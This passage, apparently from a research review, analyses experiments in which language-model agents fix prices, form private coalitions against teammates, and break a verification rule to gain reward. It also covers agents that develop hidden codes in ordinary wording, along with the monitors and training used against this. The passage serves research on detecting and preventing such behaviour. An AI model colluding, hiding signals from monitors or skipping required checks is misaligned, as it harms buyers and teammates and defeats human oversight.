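Turning on the message channel also added a step in which each seller planned its next message. This step may have led sellers to reason more about their rivals, even before they read any messages. Another control could keep the planning step but deliver blank messages or messages from another session. If asking prices stayed high, the content of the messages would not be the cause.

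### Changing the models and the pressure

In a second experiment, Agrawal and colleagues compared sellers that ran on different models. GPT-4.1 sellers traded at $91.44 on average and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers at $88.63. A group of three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude sellers traded at $89.37 and earned the highest total profit, $638, but the confidence intervals again overlap. GPT-4.1 sellers earned $603 in this experiment, compared with $451 in the first. The two experiments also had different buyers, with a mix of GPT-4.1 and Claude agents in the second, and the difference in profit between them is almost as large as the difference between sessions with and without messages.

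Outside pressure had a stronger effect on prices. In some sessions, the prompt contained a message from the seller's chief executive, which warned that the seller would be shut down if it did not maintain healthy profit margins. Other sessions used the monitor and its warning, and some combined both:

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Messages only | $90.52 | $451 |
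| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages and monitor | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, monitor and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

The monitor lowered prices when it was the only source of pressure, but made almost no difference when the chief executive demanded high margins. Prices with the monitor were slightly lower than prices without any messages, which suggests that the threat of losing a trading licence did more than restrict communication.

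The effect of the chief executive's message is harder to interpret. The message said management tracked the average price of closed trades, which gave each seller a reason to refuse a low bid, whatever the others did. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that sellers may have kept prices high under this pressure without colluding. High coordination scores from the first round make some collusive intent plausible, but the price rise alone is not enough to establish it.

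### Closing the channel after sellers have agreed

Agrawal and colleagues gave sellers the channel either from the start or not at all. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports a pilot study of what happens when the conditions change later. The agents were based on GPT-6-Luna, and the auction had five buyers, five sellers, seller chat and the same kind of pressure from a chief executive. In all five sessions, the sellers asked identical prices in every round.

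After 20 rounds, the researchers made four copies of each session and ran each copy for ten more rounds. They kept the pressure in the first copy, ended it without telling the sellers in the second, and announced its end in the third. In the fourth, they removed the pressure and erased the sellers' memory and chat. The asking price did not change in any copy. Sellers without a memory read the public record of trades and matched the price there.

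This means that the trade record can preserve an agreement after the messages that created it are gone. Hiding the record too would test whether anything else sustains the agreement. The pilot covers five sessions with one model, and sellers in an auction can easily copy the last price.

A fresh start had more effect in the study's other pilot, a pricing market with two firms. Collusion formed in three of five markets. When both firms stayed, prices remained in the collusive range in all 30 additional rounds. That fell to nine of 30 rounds when the researchers replaced one firm with a new agent, and to one of 30 when they replaced both. Replacement did not restore competition or help buyers, because the new agents opened near the highest price mentioned in the prompt, which was above the monopoly level.

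### When another model judges the chat

An informal auction experiment from 2025 tested more models. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds and could message each other. The prompts asked for profit and did not suggest coordination. Agents often proposed minimum prices or took turns winning trades. A language model, o3, read the logs and gave each game an "illegality score" out of 10. The share of games scoring at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. It was 71% for DeepSeek R1, 62% for o4-mini, 51% for o3 itself, 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 36% for Claude Opus 4 and 23% for GPT-4o.

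These rates measure what agents wrote more than what they did to the market. An agent that openly proposes a price floor may score 10 even if the others ignore it, while one that quietly follows a rival's price may score nothing. In Lee's results, DeepSeek used words for collusion more often than any other model, in 34% of its rounds, although markets of four DeepSeek sellers were among the more competitive. Half of these markets ended near the competitive price, and the agents described even that outcome as tacit collusion. The Gemini sellers that stayed at 3.00 earned less than they would have under competition, but described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

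The label "illegality" implies a legal judgement that a model is poorly placed to make. When sellers could not message each other, some arranged prices with a buyer instead, and o3 scored these games 9 or 10. Such deals may break the rules of a sealed auction, but buyers and sellers also normally agree on prices. The prompts may have encouraged agents to ignore questions of legality, since they described each agent as a mere execution program and assigned risk checks to another system.

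Other companies have seen agents coordinate when they can communicate. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models colluded through the available communication channels. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic expects some institutions to become agent-only where agents are faster or cheaper than people. Knudsen's report on the Norwegian news site Digi.no, *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* (2026), describes price cooperation and sabotage in the company's experiment. These outcomes show that agents can coordinate, but showing that messages caused the coordination would require matching runs in which the agents cannot communicate.

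### Which comparisons isolate the channel

Only a few of the available comparisons say anything about messages:

| Comparison | What differs | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues, channel on or off | The messages and the step of planning them | The effect of the channel as a whole |
| Agrawal and colleagues, with or without the monitor | The warning, the monitor and any limit on messages | Their combined effect |
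| *Sticky Collusion*, pressure kept or everything erased | Pressure, memory and chat | That the price could last without any of them |
| Lee, eleven mixes | The models | The effect of the models when nobody can talk |
| Fish and colleagues against Agrawal and colleagues | Models, market rules, number of sellers, active buyers, prompts and messages | Nothing about messages on their own |

Even the cleanest comparison depends on the rest of the prompt. The prompts in all of these markets included a profit goal, as a firm's instructions probably would. Agrawal and colleagues also told their sellers to plan using research on game theory and economics, which includes a large literature on cartels. This instruction was the same with and without messages, so it cannot explain the difference between the two conditions, but it may have made the sellers more likely to use messages to collude than a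 plainer prompt would have.

The sellers with messages kept asking for high prices even though their prompt stated that the market would close after 30 rounds. In theory, a known last round should make collusion break down, so this suggests that they followed a general habit of coordinating more than a calculation of future losses.

Stating the law in the prompt may not stop sellers from colluding. GPT-4 replied in an ordinary chat that it would not lead the user to collude and that such pricing is illegal. Yet GPT-4 sellers kept prices high in the experiments of Fish and colleagues, so being able to state the rule is not enough to prevent high prices. *Institutional AI* tested an explicit prohibition in the market-division game of Lin and colleagues. According to Lee's summary, the prohibition did not reduce collusion, but an external enforcement mechanism did. Agrawal and colleagues similarly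 found lower prices when a monitor could restrict the sellers, although pressure from a chief executive cancelled that effect.

The markets are also simpler than real ones. Sellers' costs never changed in the experiments of Fish and colleagues or Lee, so a price cut could not reflect lower costs. Fish and colleagues added random demand and a difference in quality between the two products, and prices stayed above the competitive level in both cases. But the changes in demand were small, and two sellers facing the same conditions for 300 rounds have an easy task.

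Details of the software around the model may matter as much as the market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that prices ranged from near-monopoly levels to the competitive equilibrium, depending on how the designer set up the agents. The competitive setups gave agents a summary of past prices and let them see their rivals' prices, which seemed to make coordination on high prices harder. Among Q-learning sellers, however, hiding rivals' prices removed most of the collusion, so designers cannot assume that a remedy for one kind of agent will work for the other.

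## Private and narrow channels in joint tasks

The sellers in the metals market used their message channel against buyers, whose interests differed from theirs from the start. Agents in a joint task have no such opponent, because the designer asks them to produce one result together. A coalition among them can gain only at the expense of its own team or by ignoring the task's rules. Researchers have tested whether agents do this when the rest of the team cannot read a channel, or when the channel is too narrow for the information that the rules require.

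### Measuring a coalition inside a team

Nakamura and colleagues built *Colosseum* around three workplace tasks. In the first, agents act for software engineers and divide up a list of tickets (small units of work). In the second, agents for hospital departments schedule patients while another agent, the provisioner, moves supplies between hospitals. In the third, agents arrange meetings. In each task, the agents talk for several rounds before acting, and the software calculates the team's score from all their choices.

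In the ticket task, each agent claims one ticket or none. The score rises with the number and priority of claimed tickets. It falls with each duplicate claim and with the effort the tickets require from the agents who claimed them. Only the agent itself knows its skills and free hours, so the team has a legitimate reason to communicate.

The measure of harm to each agent is its regret, the amount it could have gained by changing only its own choice:

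$$\delta_i = \max_{x_i} r_i(x_i, x_{-i}) - r_i(x)$$

Here *r*ᵢ is agent *i*'s share of the team's score, *x* stands for the choices that all the agents made, and *x*₋ᵢ for those of everyone except *i*. Suppose that four agents choose among six tickets, and that A and B share a private channel. Two tickets remain unclaimed at the end, one worth 7 to C and the other worth 8 to D:

| Agent | Value of the ticket it took | Value of its best option | Regret |
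|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The average regret is 0 inside the coalition and 2.5 outside it, so the coalition advantage is 2.5. The team earns 27 when it could have earned 32.

These numbers do not show whether A and B steered C and D away from the two better tickets or C and D misjudged the tickets on their own. A positive coalition advantage is therefore evidence of collusion only if it is larger than in similar teams without a private channel.

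### A private channel between agents with ordinary instructions

Nakamura and colleagues made this comparison for 19 models. In the control runs, all agents shared one public channel. In a second set of runs, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel, which the prompt presented no differently from the public one. In a third set, the pair also had instructions to maximize their joint reward. A language model judge scored the messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

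| Change from the control runs | Private channel, ordinary instructions | Private channel, prompt to favour the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Judge's score rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

If the channel had no effect and each model's coalition advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, the probability of a rise in 11 or more of the 19 models would be about 0.32, so the first count is consistent with chance. The probability of a rise in 15 or more would be only about 0.01.

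The researchers' own statistical tests support the same conclusion. With ordinary instructions, the private channel raised the coalition advantage by an average of 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19) and the judge's score by 0.51 (0.35 to 0.71). Nakamura and colleagues therefore describe the effect as mainly "attempted, communication-level collusion". Their abstract makes the stronger claim that most models show a propensity to collude, which the tests do not support for the agents' actions.

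Even the change in the messages may be less serious than it looks. On the simplest of the judge's three scales, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so two agents that divide up work in private could raise the score by half a point without planning anything against the team. Three people rated 36 of the transcripts. They agreed fairly well on whether collusion had occurred (0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but less well on whether agents had planned to deceive or manipulate others (0.51). The judge matched the human consensus about as closely as a single human rater did, so much of the uncertainty comes from the concept itself.

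One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did show an effect in its actions. When Nakamura and colleagues expanded its test from 10 to 50 random starting conditions, the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They chose this model because its effect had already looked large, which makes a positive result more likely, and they present the result as exploratory.

The private channel both hid some messages from the team and let two agents exchange more messages than before. Agents that talk more may coordinate better even without secrecy, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate the two effects. A further control could give the pair an extra channel of the same size that the whole team can read. If the coalition advantage rose just as much, secrecy would not be the cause.

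### Plans that do not affect the result

Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but do not follow through. One possible cause is that teammates had already taken the tickets the colluding pair wanted. The researchers tested this with Kimi-K2-Instruct by letting the pair choose first, but the pair gained little. Better tickets were available on their turn, and the agents did not take them because they coordinated badly.

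In the hospital task, agents' roles limited what a coalition could do. Some coalitions had instructions to damage the team's result even at their own expense. When such a coalition included the provisioner, the team's shortfall was 16–30% of the possible range, compared with 4–9% in ordinary runs. Coalitions made up only of departments did less damage because they controlled fewer decisions. A plain request to maximize the coalition's reward raised its advantage more than more aggressive prompts that encouraged deception.

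The opposite mismatch also occurs, where a coalition does better than its teammates but its messages look harmless. Across the 19 models, changes in coalition advantage and in the judge's score were not significantly correlated, so neither measure can replace the other.

To test a remedy, the researchers added a monitor that read the private channel and reported on the public board any coordination it found. In 40 paired runs with GPT-5.4-mini agents instructed to favour the coalition, the monitor reduced the coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42, though the interval for the reduction is wide (0.71 to 6.06). The monitor both detected the plan and revealed it to the other agents, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of detecting the plan from that of revealing it.

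The monitor was told to flag any private agreement about who takes which ticket, even one that affected no one else. With ordinary teams, it would also flag useful division of labour. Nakamura and colleagues tested it only on agents told to favour their coalition, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

### Agents that accept a channel described as unfair

The agents in *Colosseum* received the private channel without asking for it, but Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) gave agents a choice in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*. They used two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim that the cards match a target card, and only the next player may challenge the claim. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a shared river, and can freeze a neighbour for a few turns.

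The offer described the channel as secret and unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the channel opened only if the partner also agreed. Agents could refuse without penalty. Zeng and Rudzicz then repeated the offer with other wordings. A neutral version left out the unfairness but still described the access as private and exclusive, and another version raised ethical concerns about using the channel.

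| Model | Offer says "unfair" | Neutral offer | Offer raises ethical concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Mixtral 8×7B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B | 100% each | 100% each | 0% each |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 62% |
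| Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 95% |

The two models that refused the channel when it was described as unfair accepted it under the neutral description. With the same neutral wording, they accepted harmless analysis and guidance tools at most 37% of the time, so they were not simply agreeing to everything. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the neutral offer. An agent's refusal of one wording is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse the channel itself, and people who want agents to collude have no reason to call the channel unfair.

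Accepting the channel is also not quite the same as deciding to cheat. The offer came from the game's designer, so a model could reasonably treat the channel as a permitted move, especially in a game about bluffing. The designer's authority explains some of the acceptance, but not most of it. When the offer no longer named the designer as its source, acceptance fell to 52% for GPT-4.1 and to zero for Qwen2.5-7B, but eight of the twelve models still accepted at least 96% of the time.

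A partner's refusal can keep the channel closed. GPT-4.1 accepted every unfair offer, but only 30% of its channels opened, because it mostly chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner and Claude refused. For DeepSeek-R1, 23% of channels opened.

Zeng and Rudzicz had four small open-weight models play the games to see how agents used the channel. Before the channel opened in Liar's Bar, the colluding players challenged 97.6% of the claims they could have challenged. Afterwards they challenged 30.7%, and their average score rose from 10 to 32 points per game. Their messages in this game matched their actions. Of the 1,869 messages, about 80% shared a player's cards and 74% contained a promise not to challenge the partner.

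The gain left the other players worse off. Zeng and Rudzicz measured equality on a scale where 1 means equal scores. For example, if two players had 30 points each and two had 10, equality would be 0.75. The channel lowered equality from 0.74 to 0.60 in Liar's Bar and from 0.94 to 0.67 in Cleanup, where the scores of players outside the alliance almost stopped rising.

This effect on actions is stronger than the private channel's effect in *Colosseum* under ordinary instructions, but the conditions were also more favourable to collusion. The players were already competing, and the offer presented the channel as an advantage over the other players, so the setup was closer to *Colosseum*'s runs with a prompt to favour the coalition.

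### A channel too narrow for the evidence

Agents can also collude on a channel that hides nothing, if the channel prevents them from following the rules. Shi, Zhang and Yang studied this in *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (2026). *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up and uses the data that Shi and colleagues released.

Two agents work together over ten episodes. In each episode, each agent solves its own task, such as finding a bug in a program. The agents then exchange messages and decide whether to accept or reject each other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only if it has received the complete log of its partner's work. But messages are limited to 200 characters over five rounds, so an agent can send only about 1,000 characters, while a typical log has between 3,000 and 17,000. The complete log never fits, so an agent can follow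 the rule only by rejecting.

The reward favours accepting the partner's work where the rule requires rejecting it. An agent gets 10 points whenever its verdict matches the true quality of the work. In Luo and colleagues' runs, the work was correct 87% of the time, so accepting it scored 8.7 points on average and rejecting it scored 1.3. An agent that follows the rule will usually learn after the episode that its verdict was wrong.

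An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept without the log. Across the ten models that Shi and colleagues tested, 93.6% of the ten-episode sequences contained at least one such episode. On the ten sequences that Luo and colleagues used for comparison, the share of collusive episodes ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 solved more of its own tasks than any other model but colluded in 82% of episodes, so using a stronger model is no safeguard. When partners are right more often, the feedback more often contradicts an agent that follows the rule.

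The change builds up in private reflections, which each agent writes after every episode and keeps in its memory. Of 100 agents based on Qwen3.6-27B, 98 had written a reflection that relaxed the rule before they first accepted without the log. After such a reflection, an agent that was still rejecting accepted in the next episode 64% of the time, compared with 11% after any other reflection. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97% and 0%.

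It is debatable whether this is collusion. Both agents break a rule of the task and gain from it, which fits the definition used for other joint tasks, but they often need no agreement to do so. *Sticky Collusion* classified how collusion began in 15 pairs of agents for each of three models, using a slightly different version of the same game. It found an explicit agreement in five pairs of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agents, four pairs of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agents and no pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents. In the other pairs, at least one agent had relaxed the rule privately, and the two developed the same habit by responding to the same feedback. This resembles tacit collusion more than a conspiracy. The harm is also limited as long as most work is correct, although 10.5% of the untrained Qwen agents' verdicts on the narrow channel approved faulty work.

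A tight message limit therefore makes bargaining harder among sellers, but it has a different effect in this task. The 200-character limit leaves no room for the evidence behind a verdict, yet agents can easily fit in an agreement to do without it.

### Ending collusion that has already formed

*Sticky Collusion* used this game to test what stops collusion once it exists. Each pair played until both agents had accepted without the log in two episodes. As in the study's auction pilot, the researcher then continued copies of each history, with a different change in each copy. Any difference between the continuations of one history therefore comes from the change or from chance, and not from how the collusion began. The figures below show the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted:

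| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty of 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| New agent in one seat, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| New agents in both seats, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
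| New agent in one seat, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No chat history, reward stops | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| No memory at all, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude, so the reward was needed to start the collusion. Most pairs that had started colluding continued without the reward. The agents' memory contained their earlier acceptances and the reasons for them.

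The agents recalculated little when the penalty was unexplained. If partners were right 87% of the time, accepting would now lose 1.3 points on average while rejecting would still earn 1.3, but two of the three models hardly changed their behaviour. They had only four episodes to learn from the lower rewards, so a longer penalty might work better. Naming the violation helped, but reliably only for GPT-6-Luna.

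A new agent always rejected at first. Without the reward, the pair no longer colluded, but the old agent still accepted its new partner's work without the log in 73% of verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. While the reward continued, the new agent learned to accept too. Within five episodes, 13 of 15 Gemini pairs with one experienced agent colluded, compared with 4 of 15 pairs of new agents. For GPT-6-Luna, the figures were 15 of 30 runs and 2 of 15. Replacing both DeepSeek agents had no lasting benefit, because new ones learned to collude within four episodes.

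Repairing the channel was the most effective change. The researcher told the agents that they could now send complete logs, and made one agent's work faulty for three episodes. Of 45 faulty pieces of work per model, colluding GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek agents accepted none, and colluding Gemini agents accepted two. Agents without memory also accepted none. The colluding agents still used evidence once it was available.

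Agents may not check everything even when the channel is wide. *Sticky Collusion* measured whether agents rejected faulty work, but not how often they approved sound work without the log. In separate runs by Luo and colleagues, where the log could fit in the channel, untrained Qwen agents accepted work without it in 35% of verdicts, even under a lenient check that ignored formatting differences. The agents and tasks differed, but the result suggests that a designer who widens a channel should also verify that agents use it.

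*Sticky Collusion* has two further limits. It continued runs only for pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, and slower pairs may stop colluding more easily. The agents could also see their entire history. Agents that store short summaries might behave differently, although deleting one part of the memory at a time ended collusion in only one of nine cases.

### Training agents to wait for the evidence

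Luo and colleagues retrained the agents without changing the channel, the memory or the misleading feedback. An obvious approach, punishing agents for accepting faulty work, would need a very large penalty. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. If partners are right 87% of the time, the extra penalty must exceed about 11 points before rejecting work without evidence scores better than accepting it. If partners are right 95% of the time, it must exceed 36.

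The training reward therefore depended on whether the log had arrived. An agent that had received it earned 1 point for a correct verdict and lost 1 for a wrong one. An agent that had not received it lost 1 point for accepting and scored 0 for rejecting. Without the log, rejecting was better than accepting however reliable the partner was. Because an agent could earn points only by obtaining the log, the reward also discouraged agents from rejecting everything.

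Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each and tested it on ten new task sequences of ten episodes:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accept without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accept without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Same measure, beside an untrained partner | 72.5% | 8.5% |
| Own tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |
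| Work accepted after a complete log arrives on a wide channel | 92.0% | 92.3% |

The trained agents still heard that their rejections were wrong in 86% of cases, down from 91% before training. But they wrote a reflection that relaxed the rule after 32% of these messages, down from 78%. When they did write one, they accepted without the log in the next episode only 9% of the time, down from 72%.

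Training also has to preserve the agent's ability to do its own work. After four rounds of training, 80.8% of tasks were solved when Luo and colleagues rewarded only the checking, compared with 86.7% when they also rewarded the agent's own solutions.

The trained behaviour persisted when the rule was rewritten and when messages were limited to 100 or 400 characters, with collusion in at most 1.7% of episodes. All these tests used the same model, the same kinds of task and the same rule about logs, so they provide little evidence about price agreements or private coalitions. The method also relies on software that can check whether the complete log has arrived. If that check is available during use, the designer could apply it directly and block any acceptance without a log, so training is more useful where the check is available only in the laboratory.

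### Enforcement on open channels

Closing or narrowing channels can also make it harder for agents to object to rule-breaking. *Colosseum*'s monitor relied on agents being able to object when it posted private plans where the whole team could read them. In *The Troy Moment* (2026), agents working on the same software project shared a message board whose instructions did not mention enforcement or limits on the work, but the agents introduced both. In one published thread, an agent pointed out a contradiction in a specific line, and a second agent checked the claim, told the others to respect the limits of the task and escalated the problem. The thread shows that agents can enforce rules without being prompted to, but one example does not show how often they do.

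Designers can also give agents a formal way to object. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) gives agents an action for reporting others and warns that a report may lead to a ban. It also uses a separate language model to judge whether an agent broke a rule, based on its recent actions. An independent check of this kind is important because a coalition could otherwise file false reports to remove its rivals.

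An open board can also spread bad examples. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) tests this by placing one cheating agent in networks of 256, including some where every agent has six neighbours. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours did, so counting the cheaters in a connected group overstates how much cheating has spread, unless the researcher also measures how many agents cheat without an example. The same caution applies to the unsanctioned message boards of 2026.

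Partners that follow the rule seem to have more influence once agents are no longer rewarded for breaking it. In *Sticky Collusion*, after the reward stopped, a new partner that kept rejecting lowered the old agent's acceptance rate from 88% to 73% for GPT-6-Luna and from 100% to 56% for Gemini. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, where the reward continued, untrained agents accepted without the log in 69.0% of verdicts beside a trained partner and 72.5% beside an untrained one, a difference that could be due to chance.

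## Signals carried by ordinary numbers and wording

Simmons and Cachin studied hidden signals between senders and receivers who already share a code. Language-model agents usually start without one, so researchers have tested whether they can develop a code while others watch, and whether the code changes their behaviour.

Early models were poor at hiding signals in ordinary numbers and wording. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in 2024. Two copies of GPT-4 that could not communicate settled on the same simple encoding scheme about 56% of the time, but on the same complex one only about 16%. In group tests, GPT-4 agents coordinated through hidden messages without alerting an overseer about 26% of the time. The researchers concluded that these models could not manage advanced steganography, and that monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably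 contain the risk. They also warned that GPT-4 had improved sharply on its predecessors.

### Numbers as messages in four games

In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-4o agents play four classic games in which each player either cooperates or defects. Some pairs exchanged messages in English and others exchanged nothing. In the condition the researchers call covert, each agent had to communicate by writing ten numbers per round, with no meaning fixed in advance. For comparison, other agents wrote ten numbers without a stated purpose or received random numbers from outside. The designers provided the number channel for communication, so it is restricted rather than covert in the usual sense.

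The researchers treated regularity in the numbers as the sign of a signal. They measured it by entropy, scaled so that it is 1 if all numbers appear equally often and 0 if only one number ever appears:

| Source of the numbers | Entropy in one-round games |
|---|---|
| Agents told to communicate, decimal numbers | 0.39–0.54 |
| Agents told to communicate, hexadecimal numbers | 0.84–0.93 |
| Agents given no purpose for the numbers | about 0.96 |
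| Random number generator | 0.97–0.98 |

The instruction to communicate changed what the agents wrote, but low entropy does not show that they communicated, since an agent that always writes the same number has an entropy of 0 and conveys nothing. In each one-round game, the most frequent decimal number was the first payoff listed for that game (5, 3, 4 and 1). The agents may have been proposing that outcome or copying a number from their instructions. High entropy doesn't rule out communication either. Buscemi and colleagues pooled the numbers from all pairs, so the numbers could have looked random even if each pair had developed its own code. Swapping the numbers before they reached the other agent would have shown whether they influenced its choice.

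The numbers rarely improved cooperation. The researchers gave each agent either a cooperative or a selfish personality. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same incentives as the two-seller market, English messages made two selfish agents more cooperative, while numbers did not. When a cooperative agent met a selfish one, English and decimal numbers both reduced cooperation. In ten-round versions of this game, English increased cooperation in these mixed pairs, but numbers written as messages led to about as much cooperation as random numbers. Cooperation over the ten rounds correlated with the English pattern only slightly more with decimal messages (0.49) than without messages (0.44).

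The choice of games explains part of this. In Harmony, cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the other agent does, so agents don't need messages to decide what to do. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always gives a higher payoff. Defecting was also the textbook choice in the longer version, because the agents knew when it would end. Messages should matter most in Stag Hunt, where cooperating earns 4 if the other agent cooperates and 0 if it defects, while defecting earns 3 if the other agent cooperates and 2 if it defects. Yet messages in English and decimal numbers reduced cooperation there too, in mixed pairs that played one round.

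The fourth game, Snowdrift, should also reward players for knowing each other's plans, because each does best by doing the opposite of the other. But the payoffs printed for it are identical to those for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Unless this is a misprint, the experiment covered three kinds of incentive instead of four, and any difference between the two games' results came from how the games were presented or from chance.

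### Learning a code from one bit of feedback

A stronger test gives the sender something specific to convey and checks whether the receiver finds it out. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) does this with a signalling game. In each round, the sender sees one of four equally likely states and picks one of four sentences that summarize the same public report in different words. The receiver reads the sentence and guesses the state, and both agents learn only whether the guess was right. The sender is told to keep the state confidential, but also to maximize a team score. The score rises with every correct guess, but the agents do not know how it is calculated.

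The sentences have the same public meaning, so a newcomer has few clues to the code. The pair can reach perfect accuracy if the sender always uses a different sentence for each state and the receiver learns the matching. There are 24 ways to match the four sentences to the four states. Identifying the right one takes log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits, and the feedback provides at most one bit per round, so a receiver without prior expectations needs at least 4.6 rounds on average to be sure of a fixed code. A receiver that guesses correctly on three different sentences in the first three rounds can stop there, because those matches also determine the fourth.

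Dineen and colleagues tested nine pairings of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, running 15 games of 24 rounds for each. They left out two other pairings because the receiver's software calls failed on every final check. After each game, they tested the pair on 16 more states without letting it learn from them. Six of the nine pairings did better than the 25% expected by chance, and two agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95%. No monitor read the sentences in this version.

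Further games changed one condition at a time:

| Sender and receiver | Change | Accuracy without the change | Accuracy with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Sol | No feedback | 65% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Sol | Feedback replaced with scores from earlier rounds | 53% | 24% |
| Sol and Sol | No feedback after round 8 | 88% | 58% |
| Sol and Sol | Sender's memory cleared | 95% | 39% |
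| Sol and Sol | Receiver's memory cleared | 95% | 25% |

The code therefore developed through feedback, and the receiver had to remember earlier rounds to use it. When feedback stopped after round 8, accuracy stayed close to the 54% the pairs had reached by then. A sender without memory still conveyed a little information, because it kept choosing the same sentence for one of the states. The two results for Sonnet 5 and Sol in the same unchanged set-up were 65% and 53%, so even averages over 30 games vary noticeably.

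Dineen and colleagues also tested for positive listening by replacing Sonnet 5's sentence with one it had used for another state. When the replacement was worded differently, Sol guessed the state that belonged to the replacement 74% of the time and the true state 8% of the time. Most of the code was specific to the pair, as a receiver with the memory of a different game guessed correctly 33% of the time.

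### How much a message reveals and how much its reader learns

A pair can score poorly because the sender's sentences do not distinguish the states or because the receiver cannot interpret them. To separate these causes, let *P*(*m* | *s*) be the probability that the sender picks sentence *m* in state *s*, and *G*(*s* | *m*) the probability that the receiver guesses *s* after reading *m*. The accuracy that the pair achieves is

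$$J = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{s}\sum_{m} P(m \mid s)\,G(s \mid m)$$

The best accuracy attainable is what an ideal receiver would achieve if it knew the sender's habits exactly:

$$V = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\max_{s} P(m \mid s)$$

Suppose the sender uses a separate sentence for each of two states but the same sentence for the other two. Even an ideal receiver must guess between those last two, so *V* is 0.75. If the actual receiver has learned only one of the two separate sentences and otherwise guesses at random among the four states, *J* is (1 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25)/4 ≈ 0.44. The sender causes the drop from 1 to 0.75, and the receiver causes the further drop to 0.44.

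A gap between *V* and *J* means the messages already reveal more than the receiver can use. Dineen and colleagues found such a gap early in their games. They worked out each sender's code from its final messages and the true states, then applied it to messages from round four. This identified the state about 10 percentage points more often than the receiver had at the time (95% confidence interval 2 to 18). A designer who checks only whether the receiver guesses correctly would underestimate the leak, and someone who obtained the log later might recover more than the receiver ever did.

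Agents may also agree on a code before they start playing. One set of sentences described increasingly severe weather. When the sender followed that order, a new Sol receiver identified every state before any feedback. When the researchers assigned the sentences to conflict with that order, the receiver got every state wrong at first, but feedback had corrected this by round eight. With compass directions, a new receiver started at 59% even when the sender used the order both models favoured. With the sentences from the main game, it started close to chance, so shared expectations explain little of the 95%.

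Such a code is easy to learn if the sender is consistent. With a sender that never changed its code, a simple program that crosses off failed guesses for each sentence would average 99% after 24 rounds. The language-model agents did something similar, although they were told to keep the state secret and were not told to build a code. In a version where senders wrote their own messages and a monitor checked each one, pairs of Sol agents reached 98.8%, while some other senders conveyed almost nothing.

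The reward in this game conflicted with the instruction, because the team scored only when the confidential state got through. The sender may have repeated choices that had earned a point, without planning to deceive. The experiment is therefore good evidence that current models can build a hidden signal when rewarded for it, but weak evidence about agents whose reward does not depend on revealing the secret. Many ordinary tasks do create this incentive. For example, an agent that knows a supplier's confidential cost may help its partner make a better offer by hinting at that cost.

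### Finding a partner in public conversation

The sender and receiver in this game knew who their partner was. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) studied how agents might find a partner when approaching the wrong agent could get them reported. They simulated a workplace channel where three, five or seven agents discussed an engineering project. Two of the agents, the schemers, had the hidden goal of finding any other schemers, but did not know whether there were any. All messages were public, and a conversation lasted at most 15 rounds.

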